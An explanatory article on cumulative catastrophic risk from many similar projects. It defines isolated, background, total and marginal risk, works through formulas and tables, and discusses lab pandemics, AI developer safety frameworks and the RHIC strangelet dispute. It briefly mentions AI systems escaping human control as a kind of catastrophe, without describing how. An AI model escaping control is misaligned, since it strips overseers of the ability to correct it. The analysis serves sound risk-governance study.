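# Cumulative catastrophic risk from many similar projects, and what one more project adds

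## What are total, isolated and marginal risk?

Cumulative catastrophic risk is the danger that a group of similar projects poses together. It arises when several projects could cause the same kind of catastrophe, such as reactors that could melt down, laboratories that could release a pandemic virus, or companies whose AI systems could escape human control. Here, a field means all the projects that could cause the same kind of catastrophe. People who study or regulate a field want to know how likely it is that at least one of its projects will cause the catastrophe, and how much of that likelihood depends on one particular project.

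In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger imagined a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a global pandemic. Its staff then learn of a second laboratory that is just as careless. Krueger thinks this news obviously does not make their own work any more acceptable, and he used the case as part of a wider argument against the use of marginal risk in AI policy.

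Some people who work with viruses reason the other way. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note that biosecurity research occasionally includes the argument that if several laboratories already handle a virus, one more may seem to add little risk, whereas a laboratory that takes up a novel pathogen introduces a new danger. They add that this research is strictly regulated. Part of the disagreement with Krueger is moral, since the staff might be doing wrong even if they added very little to the world's danger. But part of it is about how much likelier a pandemic becomes because this laboratory is open. The everyday word "risk" is too imprecise for that question because it covers several different numbers.

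### One example, four numbers

Imagine 100 equally likely ways the next ten years could go. In 20 of these futures, the projects that already exist cause the catastrophe. A new project would cause it in 5 if it were the only project in the world. Both the existing projects and the new one fail in just one of the futures. The catastrophe therefore happens in 24 of the 100 futures if the new project goes ahead, and in 20 if it does not.

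The new project's isolated risk (p) is the probability that it causes the catastrophe if it is the only project, which is 5% here. The background risk (Q) is the risk from all the other projects, which is 20%. The total risk is the probability that at least one project in the field causes the catastrophe over a stated period, and over the ten years used here it is 24%. The marginal risk is the total risk with the new project minus the total risk without it, which is four percentage points.

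Stating marginal risk in percentage points is safer than stating it as a proportion, because a proportion can make a small increase sound alarming. The new project raises the total by a fifth, but it would also do so if the background risk were 0.2% and the project added 0.04 points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares heart attacks with shark attacks. Heart attacks kill far more people, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would do far more harm than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

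Documents about AI companies also use the term "absolute risk", meaning risk stated without comparison to anything. Some use it for the risk from one company and others for the risk from everyone, so a reader has to check which is meant. Williams and colleagues explain that assessors often prefer marginal risk because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so nobody has good grounds for an absolute figure, but a comparison can still be meaningful. For example, an assessor can find out whether a chatbot helps a novice more than a search engine does without knowing the probability of an attack.

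### Marginal compared with what?

"Without the project" does not describe any particular world until someone says what else that world contains. Three answers are common.

An assessor can use a world without the technology as the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does this for misuse. It breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps and uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert advice to estimate how each step would go without language models. It then makes a second estimate with the models included, and the difference is the marginal risk. According to the paper, the procedure works differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because these have no such baseline. That risk would be zero without AI, so all of it counts as marginal.

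A second choice is the world of some past year. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes standards that a company fixes at one date, such as 2023, and never adjusts. A fixed date gives everyone a clear point of comparison, but it doesn't account for threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI. The report also warns that a developer who keeps to a fixed date may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards.

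The assessor can instead use today's world, including every current rival, as the baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that, by this measure, an AI model that people can download and run themselves adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The framework also cautions that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm may follow, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections.

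How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the kind of danger. In an invented example of misuse, terrorists have a 1% chance over ten years of carrying out a large biological attack without AI. An existing chatbot raises the chance to 3%, and a new, equally capable one raises it to 3.1%, because a few people use the new one who would never have tried the old. The new chatbot, taken alone, adds two percentage points compared with a world without AI, but only a tenth of a point compared with today's world. Both figures are correct. In the example of the hundred futures, the same change of baseline only moves the answer from five points to four. The baseline matters more for misuse because a terrorist needs only one helpful chatbot and gains little from a second, whereas each project can have its own accident.

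*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews the safety policies of AI developers and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. It cautions that a drift towards the present-day baseline would let each model look safe while the cumulative risk became unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this process "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and warns of exponential growth in the overall risk. Growth can be exponential if assessors judge each increase as a proportion of the existing risk. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to a small existing total, 25 models could multiply it more than tenfold. If each is allowed to add only a fixed hundredth of a percentage point, the total grows at most linearly with the number of models.

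European transport regulators have long used a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites it as related to marginal risk, but the two are only partly alike. GAMAB compares the new system's risk with the old one's and does not account for their combined risk. If a new railway meets the standard but runs alongside the existing ones instead of replacing them, the country should expect more accidents than before.

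"The world as it stands" also needs to be defined. Koessler and colleagues point out that it may or may not include the company's own earlier systems, and that an assessor might also count systems that competitors are expected to release. They warn that if assessors count those expected releases, every company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### Disasters that can happen twice

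One of the hundred futures contained two failures, and whether the second adds harm depends on the type of disaster. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the second failure adds no harm because nobody is left to harm, so extinction is a once-only catastrophe. Reactor meltdowns and most pandemics are repeatable disasters, which can happen again and add to the harm already done.

The relevant measure for a once-only catastrophe is the probability of at least one event, while for a repeatable disaster it is usually the expected number of events, which is the average across all possible futures. Suppose the disaster in the example is a pandemic, and the existing laboratories cause exactly one in each of their twenty bad futures. The new laboratory raises the total across the hundred futures from 20 pandemics to 25, so the expected number rises from 0.20 to 0.25. It therefore adds its full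 0.05 to the expected number, but only four percentage points to the probability of at least one pandemic.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general rule that expected losses add up whether or not the risks are independent, provided that nobody counts the same loss twice. This condition matters for pandemics. If two laboratories leak the same virus in the same winter, many of the people infected by the second leak would have caught the virus from the first, so the combined harm is less than double that of one leak. The assessor has to define the probability of a particular catastrophe separately.

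The type of accident doesn't always determine a disaster's class, either. Another virus could do the same damage after one that killed a few million people, but not after one that ended civilisation. The Frontier Model Forum lists irreversibility and the speed at which harm could arrive among the features of the extreme risks that AI companies' safety frameworks address. Many of those harms, such as a large cyberattack, could still happen more than once.

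### Time, independence and common causes

Krueger's 1% a month is a hazard rate, which is the probability of disaster per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. If the rate is constant, a laboratory that has gone five years without causing a pandemic still has a 1% chance of causing one next month. Total risk also depends on the period considered, since a laboratory that stays open for ten years runs the monthly risk for ten times as many months as one that closes after a year.

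Industries set risk limits in different units. Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules limit the probability of certain catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight-hour, while nuclear regulators set limits per reactor-year. For AI, they suggest that twelve months might fit the business calendar, but note that a group that used an AI system to develop a biological weapon could need several years, so the harm would fall outside that period.

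Risks are independent if learning whether one project failed would not change your estimate of the risk from the others. The risks from two laboratories on different continents, with their own staff, suppliers and procedures, might be nearly independent. They are not independent if both laboratories could fail from a common cause, such as protective suits with the same faulty seam or a published safety procedure that does not work. A common cause can be an event, such as an earthquake that damages several reactors at once, or a fact that was true all along but that nobody knew.

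If failures are independent, the new project fails in 5% of the twenty futures where the others fail, which gives the one shared future in the example. But a common cause could put all five of its failures inside those twenty, in which case the new project would add nothing to the probability of a once-only catastrophe. If its failures never coincided with the others', it would add the full five percentage points. The isolated and background risks are the same in all three cases, so you can't calculate the marginal risk from them alone.

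### Separate approvals, one world

Regulators usually approve each project separately, and no authority tracks the total risk. They do add up risks within a project. According to Koessler and colleagues, American rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of thirty in a million for each of three dangers, which were explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The industry later moved to a single limit of one in ten thousand for the three combined, which is roughly their sum. But a limit per launch or per reactor-year does not depend on how many launches or reactors there are. If a country doubles its number of reactors and each one just meets the limit, the expected number of accidents doubles without any operator breaking a rule.

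The number of high-containment laboratories, which are equipped for dangerous pathogens, began to grow in the United States in the 1990s and grew faster after the anthrax attack of 2001, but nobody kept track of their total risk. Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, which agency was responsible for tracking the expansion and determining the aggregate risks, among other things (*High-Containment Laboratories*, 2009). In later testimony, also titled *High-Containment Laboratories*, GAO told Congress that no federal agency knew how many of these laboratories the country had or what aggregate risks their expansion had created. For AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still lists as unsolved how to describe risk in a way that allows comparison between companies and also shows how it accumulates across all of them.

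When nobody measures the total risk, the isolated risk is often the only figure an approving body has, and it can be a poor guide to what the project adds. The two can differ for three reasons. First, if the catastrophe can happen only once, a project's own failure makes no difference in futures where another project has already caused it. Second, the projects may change one another's risks, as when Krueger's two laboratories compete for a discovery and both take less care, or when one warns the other about a faulty procedure. Third, other people may respond to whether the project exists. If the first laboratory closed, its funders might pay for a replacement elsewhere, or the second laboratory might lose its reason to continue.

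## How much does one more project add if the risks are independent?

Suppose the risks are independent, and nobody opens or closes another project in response to the new one. Marginal risk can then be lower than isolated risk only because the new project may fail in cases where another project also fails. A short calculation gives the size of this overlap.

The calculation starts with the chance that nothing goes wrong. A laboratory with a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe has a 99% chance of avoiding it. Two such laboratories both avoid it with a probability of 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the total risk is 1.99%. Each further laboratory multiplies the chance of escape by another 0.99. For n independent projects, each with isolated risk p:

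total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Engineers call this kind of arrangement a series system, meaning that the whole system fails if any one part does. In an old string of Christmas lights, for example, one failed bulb darkens the whole string. A second dangerous laboratory likewise raises the total risk, because a catastrophe could then start at either one. A backup has the opposite effect. If a hospital needs only one working generator, and each generator independently has a 1% chance of failing, adding a second cuts the chance of losing power from 1% to 0.01%.

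### The chance that nobody else causes it

Now let a new project join a field whose background risk is Q. The existing projects all avoid the catastrophe with probability 1 − Q, and the new one avoids it with probability 1 − p. The total risk with the new project is therefore 1 − (1 − Q)(1 − p). Subtracting the risk that was there before gives the marginal risk:

marginal risk = 1 − (1 − Q)(1 − p) − Q = p(1 − Q)

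A new project adds its isolated risk multiplied by the chance that nobody else causes the catastrophe. In the example of the hundred futures, that is 5% × 80%, or four percentage points.

The projects can have different risks. Suppose three existing projects have isolated risks of 2%, 5% and 10%. The probability Q that they all avoid the catastrophe is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 83.8%, so a newcomer with an isolated risk of 1% adds 0.84 percentage points and one with an isolated risk of 8% adds 6.7. The number of existing projects affects a newcomer's marginal risk only through Q. A single project with a 50% risk reduces that marginal risk as much as 69 projects with a 1% risk each.

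Reliability engineers use the same expression to decide which part of a machine to focus on. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides, defines a part's "improvement potential" as the gain in the system's reliability if that part were perfect. For two independent parts in series, this is p(1 − Q), the part's own chance of failure times the chance that the other part works. The expression is the same because a perfect part, like an absent project, cannot cause a failure. Rausand also shows that the least reliable part in a series system has the greatest improvement potential. Likewise, the most dangerous project in a field adds the most risk. Rausand warns that the underlying measure of importance, named after Z. W. Birnbaum, does not work in its usual form when parts can fail from a common cause.

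### How crowded does the field have to be?

The table applies the formula to projects that each have an isolated risk of 1%. The second column is the sum of the existing projects' risks, for comparison with their true total risk.

| Projects already in the field | Sum of their isolated risks | Their total risk (Q) | What the next project adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 points |
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.99 points |
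| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 0.90 points |
| 69 | 69% | 50% | 0.50 points |
| 230 | 230% | 90% | 0.10 points |

The last column falls slowly. The eleventh project still adds nine-tenths of its isolated risk, and the added risk falls to half the isolated risk only when the other projects together have a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe. The smaller the isolated risk, the more projects it takes to reach that point. If each project has a risk of one in 10,000, it takes about 6,900 others. The number of others needed is approximately 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by the isolated risk.

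The risk added by each new project falls much sooner when the projects are very dangerous. If each has an isolated risk of 50%, the first adds 50 percentage points, the second 25 and the third 12.5. But two such projects already bring the total risk to 75%. In general, a project's marginal risk stays near its isolated risk until the field's total risk is large.

In a fairly safe field, an assessor doesn't need a precise estimate of the background risk, Q. A new project adds 98% of the risk it would pose alone, p, if Q is 2%, and 96% if Q is 4%. The uncertainty about p will usually be far greater than the difference between these figures. Precision about Q matters only when Q is high, where a rise from 90% to 95% halves the risk a new project adds.

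The rule also means that a developer can't consistently claim both that the field is safe and that its own project adds much less than its isolated risk because so many others are doing the same thing. If the risks are independent, a project adds just a tenth of its isolated risk only when the others together have a 90% chance of causing the catastrophe. A developer who believes that the whole field's risk is below 5% has to accept that its own project adds at least 95% of its isolated risk.

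### Adding up the isolated risks

Adding up the isolated risks gives a quick estimate of the total, which is np for n projects that each carry risk p. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a manual on how component faults combine into larger failures, explains why this estimate is never too low. The sum of two probabilities counts twice any future in which both events happen, while the probability that at least one happens counts it once. This is true even if the events are dependent. The sum is therefore an upper bound on total risk, provided that each isolated risk still applies when the other projects are present.

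According to the handbook, the sum is also accurate for two independent events if each has a probability below about 10%. With many projects, the sum must also be small. If a hundred projects each carry a 1% risk, the risks sum to 100%, but the total risk is 63%. A small sum overstates the total risk by a fraction roughly equal to half the sum, so a sum of 10% is about a twentieth too high.

A worse mistake is to use the sum as the background risk, Q, when calculating what a new project adds. This makes the new project look safer than it is, whereas overestimating the total errs on the side of caution. With 69 other projects at 1% each, the next one adds 0.50 percentage points, but an assessor who takes Q to be 69% would calculate 0.31. With 100 others the same method gives zero, and with 230 it gives a negative number, which would mean that the new project reduces the total risk.

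### Two careless laboratories

Krueger's two laboratories each run a 1% risk of catastrophe per month, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points to the total risk in one month. When the staff of one laboratory learn about the other, they can lower their estimate of the risk their own work adds by only 0.01 percentage points. Because that added risk has hardly changed, Krueger's judgement that the news does not make their work acceptable has a numerical basis as well as a moral one.

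If accidents at different laboratories are independent, the fact that several already handle the virus is no reason to think that one more adds little risk. That reasoning might hold for theft, because a thief needs only one source, as does the terrorist who wants a chatbot's help.

Overlap matters more over longer periods. Over ten years, one of Krueger's laboratories would have a 70% chance of causing at least one pandemic, and two together would have a 91% chance. The second laboratory then adds 21 percentage points, less than a third of the risk it would pose alone.

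But most pandemics are repeatable disasters, and adding up the individual risks gives their expected number exactly. Each laboratory runs a 1% risk in each of 120 months, so each adds 1.2 pandemics to the expected number over ten years, whether or not the other exists. The same is true when there are many projects. If 230 projects each have a 1% chance of causing one disaster, the next such project raises the expected number of disasters from 2.30 to 2.31, exactly as much as the first one did, but it raises the probability of at least one disaster by only 0.10 percentage points. If every disaster does equal damage, an assessor who reports only the rise in probability leaves out nine-tenths of the new project's expected harm.

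This reasoning assumes that the laboratories would carry on unchanged after a pandemic, but they might not. If governments reacted to the first laboratory-made pandemic by closing every laboratory of that type, the field could cause only one, and p(1 − Q) would be the right formula even though pandemics in general can recur. So an assessor has to ask both whether the world could suffer a second disaster and what would happen to the rest of the field after the first.

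### The choice of period

*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, from the philosopher David Thorstad's blog Reflective altruism, gives the cumulative risk over N units of time, such as centuries, as 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the risk in each unit. The same formula gives the cumulative risk from N projects, where r is the risk from each project. Ten facilities that run for ten years therefore create the same total risk as a hundred that run for one year, if they all have the same constant hazard rate.

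If each facility has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a new facility adds half as much risk over one year when there are about 693 others as when there are none. Over a century, each facility has a 9.5% risk on its own, and only about seven others are needed to halve what a new one adds. In both cases, the other facilities contribute about 700 facility-years of exposure.

An applicant who wants a project to look harmless could therefore choose either period. Suppose the applicant wants to build an eighth facility alongside seven existing ones. Over one year, the eighth adds more than 99% of its isolated risk, but the applicant can point out that this is only about 0.1 percentage points. Over a century, it adds 4.7 points, which is a lot, but the applicant can describe this as barely half the isolated risk because the other facilities will probably cause the disaster anyway. That description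 is accurate only if all seven keep running for a hundred years without becoming safer. If regulators closed or repaired some of them, Q would fall and the eighth facility would add more risk.

In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg distinguishes "state risks", which build up for as long as a situation lasts, from "transition risks", which come all at once. A facility that stores a dangerous virus creates a state risk, and a single hazardous experiment creates a transition risk. The experiment's isolated risk is the same whether it is assessed over one year or a hundred, but its marginal risk depends on the period because the background risk from everything else grows over time.

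The expected waiting time until a disaster measures risk without requiring a choice of period. If one facility has a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year and runs indefinitely, the average wait is 1,000 years. Independent hazard rates add up (almost exactly, when they are this small), so a second facility doubles the rate and cuts the wait to 500 years. The third shortens the wait by another 167 years, and the tenth by only 11. Each added facility therefore shortens the wait by less than the one before, although over a single year the second facility adds almost exactly as much risk as the first.

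The measures disagree because the waiting time gives distant centuries the same weight as the near future, and by then the first facility alone will probably have caused the disaster. Within the next hundred years, the two risks overlap only slightly: the first facility removes an average of 4.8 disaster-free years, and the second removes another 4.5. Someone who cares equally about every year that humanity might survive has a reason to use the waiting time. But a waiting time of 1,000 years depends on what the facilities will be like many centuries from now, which nobody knows. For a decision about the next few decades, the second facility does nearly as much damage as the first.

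### Small chances of ruin, repeated

The same formula applies to repeated exposures, so a risk that looks negligible once may be serious if people keep taking it. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) applies this reasoning to ruin, a loss that allows no recovery, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and can't keep playing. Mathematically, ruin is an absorbing barrier, a state that ends the process once reached.

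Taleb and colleagues consider someone who accepts a tiny chance of ruin as a one-off and survives. The next one-off risk looks just as reasonable, so the person accepts that too. If this continues, the probability of ruin approaches 100%. With a risk of one in 10,000 each time, the probability reaches 50% after about 6,900 exposures and 99% after about 46,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

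Taleb and colleagues do not extend this to every serious danger. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear energy, because they regard the harm as local and well studied. They would be more cautious about large amounts, which might carry unseen risks. They also reject the argument that a practice must be safe because nothing has gone wrong yet, comparing it to calling Russian roulette safe because the last shot killed nobody. Someone who took a one-in-10,000 risk a thousand times would have about a 90% chance of surviving, so a thousand safe trials are weak evidence that the risk is lower than one in 10,000.

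Even when the risks are independent, ruin is certain only if exposure continues without end and the hazard rate doesn't fall too fast. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, examine both conditions for a being that copies itself and survives as long as one copy does. If the risk of losing every copy stays the same in each period, the being will certainly die eventually, but it has some chance of living forever if the risk falls quickly enough. For example, when the risk at time t is proportional to 1/tᵅ, α must be greater than 1, because only then do the risks over all future time add up to a finite amount.

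If humanity faces a 1% risk of ruin this century and the risk halves every century after that, the risks sum to 2%, and the chance that ruin ever comes is also about 2%. If the risk instead declines more slowly, to a half of 1% in the second century, a third of 1% in the third, a quarter of 1% in the fourth, and so on, the risks have no finite sum, so ruin is certain eventually. But it would take more than 10²⁹ centuries for the chance of ruin to reach 50%. A proof that ruin is inevitable may therefore be no guide to the risk over any period that matters to a decision.

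Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state in *Existential Risk and Growth* that civilisation's long-term survival is possible if and only if the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time is finite. They think this could happen because a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard rate might rise at first and later fall towards zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that moving faster can lower cumulative risk, which is almost the opposite of what Taleb's argument might suggest. If the danger comes from the world's current level of technology, stopping there keeps the hazard rate positive for ever and makes catastrophe certain. A society that moves on faster spends less time in each dangerous state, which improves its chances if the later states are safe enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this changes if the danger comes from the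 act of developing each technology. When every new experiment carries its own fixed risk, a society can lower its risk by avoiding experiments, and hurrying through them only brings the same risk forward. Taleb's repeated one-off risks resemble these experiments, so his argument for refusing them is stronger than it would be for a danger that persists while people wait.

Even so, the repeated-ruin argument does not show that a single exposure carries more than its own one-in-10,000 risk. Taken literally, the advice to treat ruin as inevitable could even favour the next project. If the other projects are certain to cause the catastrophe, then Q is 100% and p(1 − Q) is zero, so one more project adds nothing to the probability and can only make the catastrophe come sooner. The argument is stronger against limiting the risk of each project separately. If a regulator approves 10,000 projects that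 each carry a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin, the total risk is 63%.

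## What changes if the projects share causes or endanger one another?

The formula p(1 − Q) applies only if the risks are independent. Projects that use the same technology may all be safe or all be dangerous, depending on a fact that nobody knows yet. In that case, the next project usually adds less risk than the formula gives. Projects can also make one another more dangerous, as satellites do when they crowd the same orbits. The next project can then add several times the risk it would pose alone.

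### A danger that every project shares

Suppose several laboratories plan to use a new technology, and the probability that it can cause a catastrophe at all is q. If it can, each project triggers the catastrophe with probability r, independently of the others. If it can't, every project is safe. Each project's isolated risk is then q × r, and for n projects:

total risk = q(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

If q is 2% and r is 50%, the isolated risk is 1%. The second project adds only 0.5 percentage points, because the first has already caused the catastrophe in half of the futures where the second would. The third adds 0.25 points. The total never exceeds 2%, however many projects join, because the technology is harmless in the other 98% of futures. Ten independent projects with the same isolated risk would bring the total to 9.6%.

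A project that joins n others adds p(1 − r)ⁿ, so how quickly the added risk falls as n grows depends on r, not p. The isolated risk is 1% in every row of this table.

| Chance that the technology is dangerous (q) | Chance that each project then triggers the catastrophe (r) | What the second project adds | Total risk from ten projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.99 points | 9.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.90 points | 6.5% |
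| 2% | 50% | 0.50 points | 2.0% |
| 1% | 100% | 0 points | 1.0% |

The first row is the independent case, because everyone already knows that the technology is dangerous and only luck separates the projects.

If the projects share a danger, a developer can consistently claim both that the field is fairly safe and that its own project adds very little risk, which it couldn't do if the risks were independent. In the third row's field, the total risk is only 2%, and a newcomer that joins ten other projects adds about a thousandth of a percentage point. But the developer has to believe that r is high, meaning that if the technology is dangerous, rival projects will almost certainly cause the catastrophe anyway. All eleven projects could truthfully claim to add very little risk, and together they would still expose the world to a 2% risk.

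The expected number of repeatable disasters is the same as with independent risks, but the disasters cluster. If no project stops after the first disaster, ten projects in the third row cause 0.1 disasters on average, because there is a 2% chance of a world in which they cause about five.

Safety engineers often use a different model of common causes, the "beta factor" model described in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). It is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The model divides each component's failures into independent ones and common-cause events that disable the whole group, and beta is the common-cause share. If beta is 50% and each project has a 1% risk, the second project adds about 0.5 points, as in the third row. But the third project also adds about 0.5 points, because half of its failures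 are still independent, and ten projects bring the total to 5.4% instead of 2.0%. As the paper notes, models can give the same failure probabilities for every pair of components but different ones for larger groups, so we can't work out what the tenth project adds just from how often two projects fail together.

### What a safe first run teaches

If projects share a danger, people can learn about all of them by watching one. With q at 2% and r at 50%, the technology is dangerous in 200 of 10,000 equally likely futures, and the first project causes the catastrophe in 100 of those. If the first project runs safely, 9,900 futures remain possible, and the technology is dangerous in 100 of them. The probability that it is dangerous has fallen from 2% to about 1%, and the next project's isolated risk from 1% to about 0.5%. After ten safe runs, the probability that the technology is dangerous is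 about one in 50,000.

A safe run is strong evidence of safety only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused a disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in each project. One safe run then lowers the probability of danger only to 9.1%. If the risks are independent and their size is known, a safe run provides no information about later risks, and the next project is as risky as the first.

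Even when r is high, survival can be weak evidence of safety, partly because disasters can take time to become visible. Suppose that only a fifth of the disasters a first project might have started would be visible by now. Seeing no disaster from that project then lowers the probability that the technology is dangerous from 2% to 1.8%, and there is a 0.8% chance that a disaster is already under way.

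Later projects may also be more powerful. If the danger begins above some energy, dose or scale that the first project never reached, the first project's safe run is no evidence that a successor above that threshold would be safe.

A third difficulty is that nobody is left to observe an extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had not survived. They argue that Earth's long history therefore does not rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years and that ours has been extremely lucky. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show how this effect leads people to underestimate risk. Suppose a catastrophe strikes half of all planets, and observers later appear on every planet that escaped but on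 only a tenth of those that were hit. Only one observer in eleven would find a catastrophe in their planet's past, although the true rate is one in two.

This problem is clearest for the distant past, before anyone existed to make a forecast. It is less clear that it stops people from learning from having survived a series of projects they planned. Someone who was alive beforehand and gave the technology a 2% chance of being dangerous can reasonably treat survival as a result that might have gone the other way.

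### The dispute over particle colliders

Particle colliders are an extreme case of a shared danger because every machine tests the same laws of physics. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. Some people feared that it might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle of matter that contains many strange quarks. In the worst case, a strangelet would absorb the nuclei around it and grow until it had converted the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history, recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but that questions about RHIC's safety multiplied in the media.

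Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist reviewed the danger in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They list four conditions that a strangelet disaster would require. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, heavy-ion collisions would have to be able to make such lumps, and the stable form would have to carry a negative charge so that it attracted nuclei. They explain why experts consider each condition unlikely. The review also rejects two other scenarios, a black hole that swallows the Earth and vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state.

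These conditions are facts about nature, so they hold for every collider of this kind or for none. The chance that they hold corresponds to q, while r depends on how often a collision would make a dangerous strangelet. RHIC's planners expected about 200 billion gold collisions over ten years. If one collision in ten billion made a dangerous strangelet, RHIC would almost certainly make one, and a second collider would add almost nothing to the risk. If the chance per collision were far smaller, r would be small too, and the risks from separate machines would add up almost as if they were independent.

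Physicists had evidence about safety before a first run because nature had already performed similar experiments. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on the Moon's surface at energies that an older Brookhaven accelerator could reach, and none has destroyed the Moon. Physicists later applied the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. According to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), cosmic rays that hit the Sun have already repeated the LHC's whole experimental programme about a billion times.

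The argument assumes that natural collisions are similar enough to artificial ones. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a way this assumption could fail. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so any strangelet produced would move fast and probably break up. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest and survive. Dar and colleagues therefore looked at rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. If these collisions produced slow strangelets, the strangelets would end up in new stars and make them explode, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do.

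Dar and colleagues used the observed number of supernovae to calculate that each RHIC collision had less than a one in 10¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet. The risk was therefore at most two in a billion per year, or one in 50 million over ten years. They concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the true risk equalled their upper limit, the average wait for a disaster would be 500 million years, and a run of that length would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

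The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out this mistake and several others in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003). Kent stressed that the calculations gave upper bounds, not estimates. The true risk might be zero, and Kent thought the theoretical arguments for safety were good. But several physicists had said that the bounds alone were reassuring. To test that claim, Kent asked whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the bound. With six billion people alive, a one in 50 million risk of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The weakest bound in the revised review, one in 100,000, means 60,000 expected deaths.

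The first version of the review had described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues withdrew this description and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, but maintained that the theoretical arguments were sufficient. Kent accepts this as a scientific response but objects to how the public decision was made. As far as he knew, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version, and Brookhaven never sought fresh approval.

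In a note he added in 2015, Kent suggests that the reviewers might have gone wrong by treating the Moon's survival as strong evidence against even a small risk. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, then on the reviewers' most cautious assumptions cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 on the Moon, and its survival would be practically impossible. But if RHIC's risk were one in 10,000, the Moon would have received one dangerous strangelet on average, with a 37% chance of receiving none. Its survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a large risk from RHIC but only weak evidence against a risk of one in 10,000.

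Even these bounds depend on assumptions about strangelets, which nobody has seen. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent shows that the Moon gives no useful bound if only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold make dangerous strangelets. The supernova bound fails if strangelets last between a millionth of a second and a million years, because those made in space would decay before they reached a star, but those made at RHIC would have time to hit the surrounding matter. Jaffe and colleagues reply that such loopholes make the bounds inapplicable without making a disaster any more likely.

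Some people involved in the decision proposed an "asteroid test", under which a collider would be acceptable if its risk were below the natural risk of extinction by asteroid impact. Kent puts that natural risk at roughly one in a billion per year. He thinks that one danger is no reason to accept another that people could avoid. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes. The asteroid test resembles the misuse of a background risk in a marginal assessment. An asteroid risk this small leaves the collider's marginal risk almost exactly equal to its isolated risk.

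RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, after 25 years, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). That record is strong evidence that such collisions do not usually cause a quick disaster, but almost no evidence against a risk as small as one in 50 million or against a slow disaster. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes the concern that a strangelet might grow inside the Earth for many years before anyone noticed.

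### A flaw in the safety argument

A technology can also be dangerous because the argument for its safety is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The full probability has two parts:

probability of catastrophe = (probability if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (probability if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

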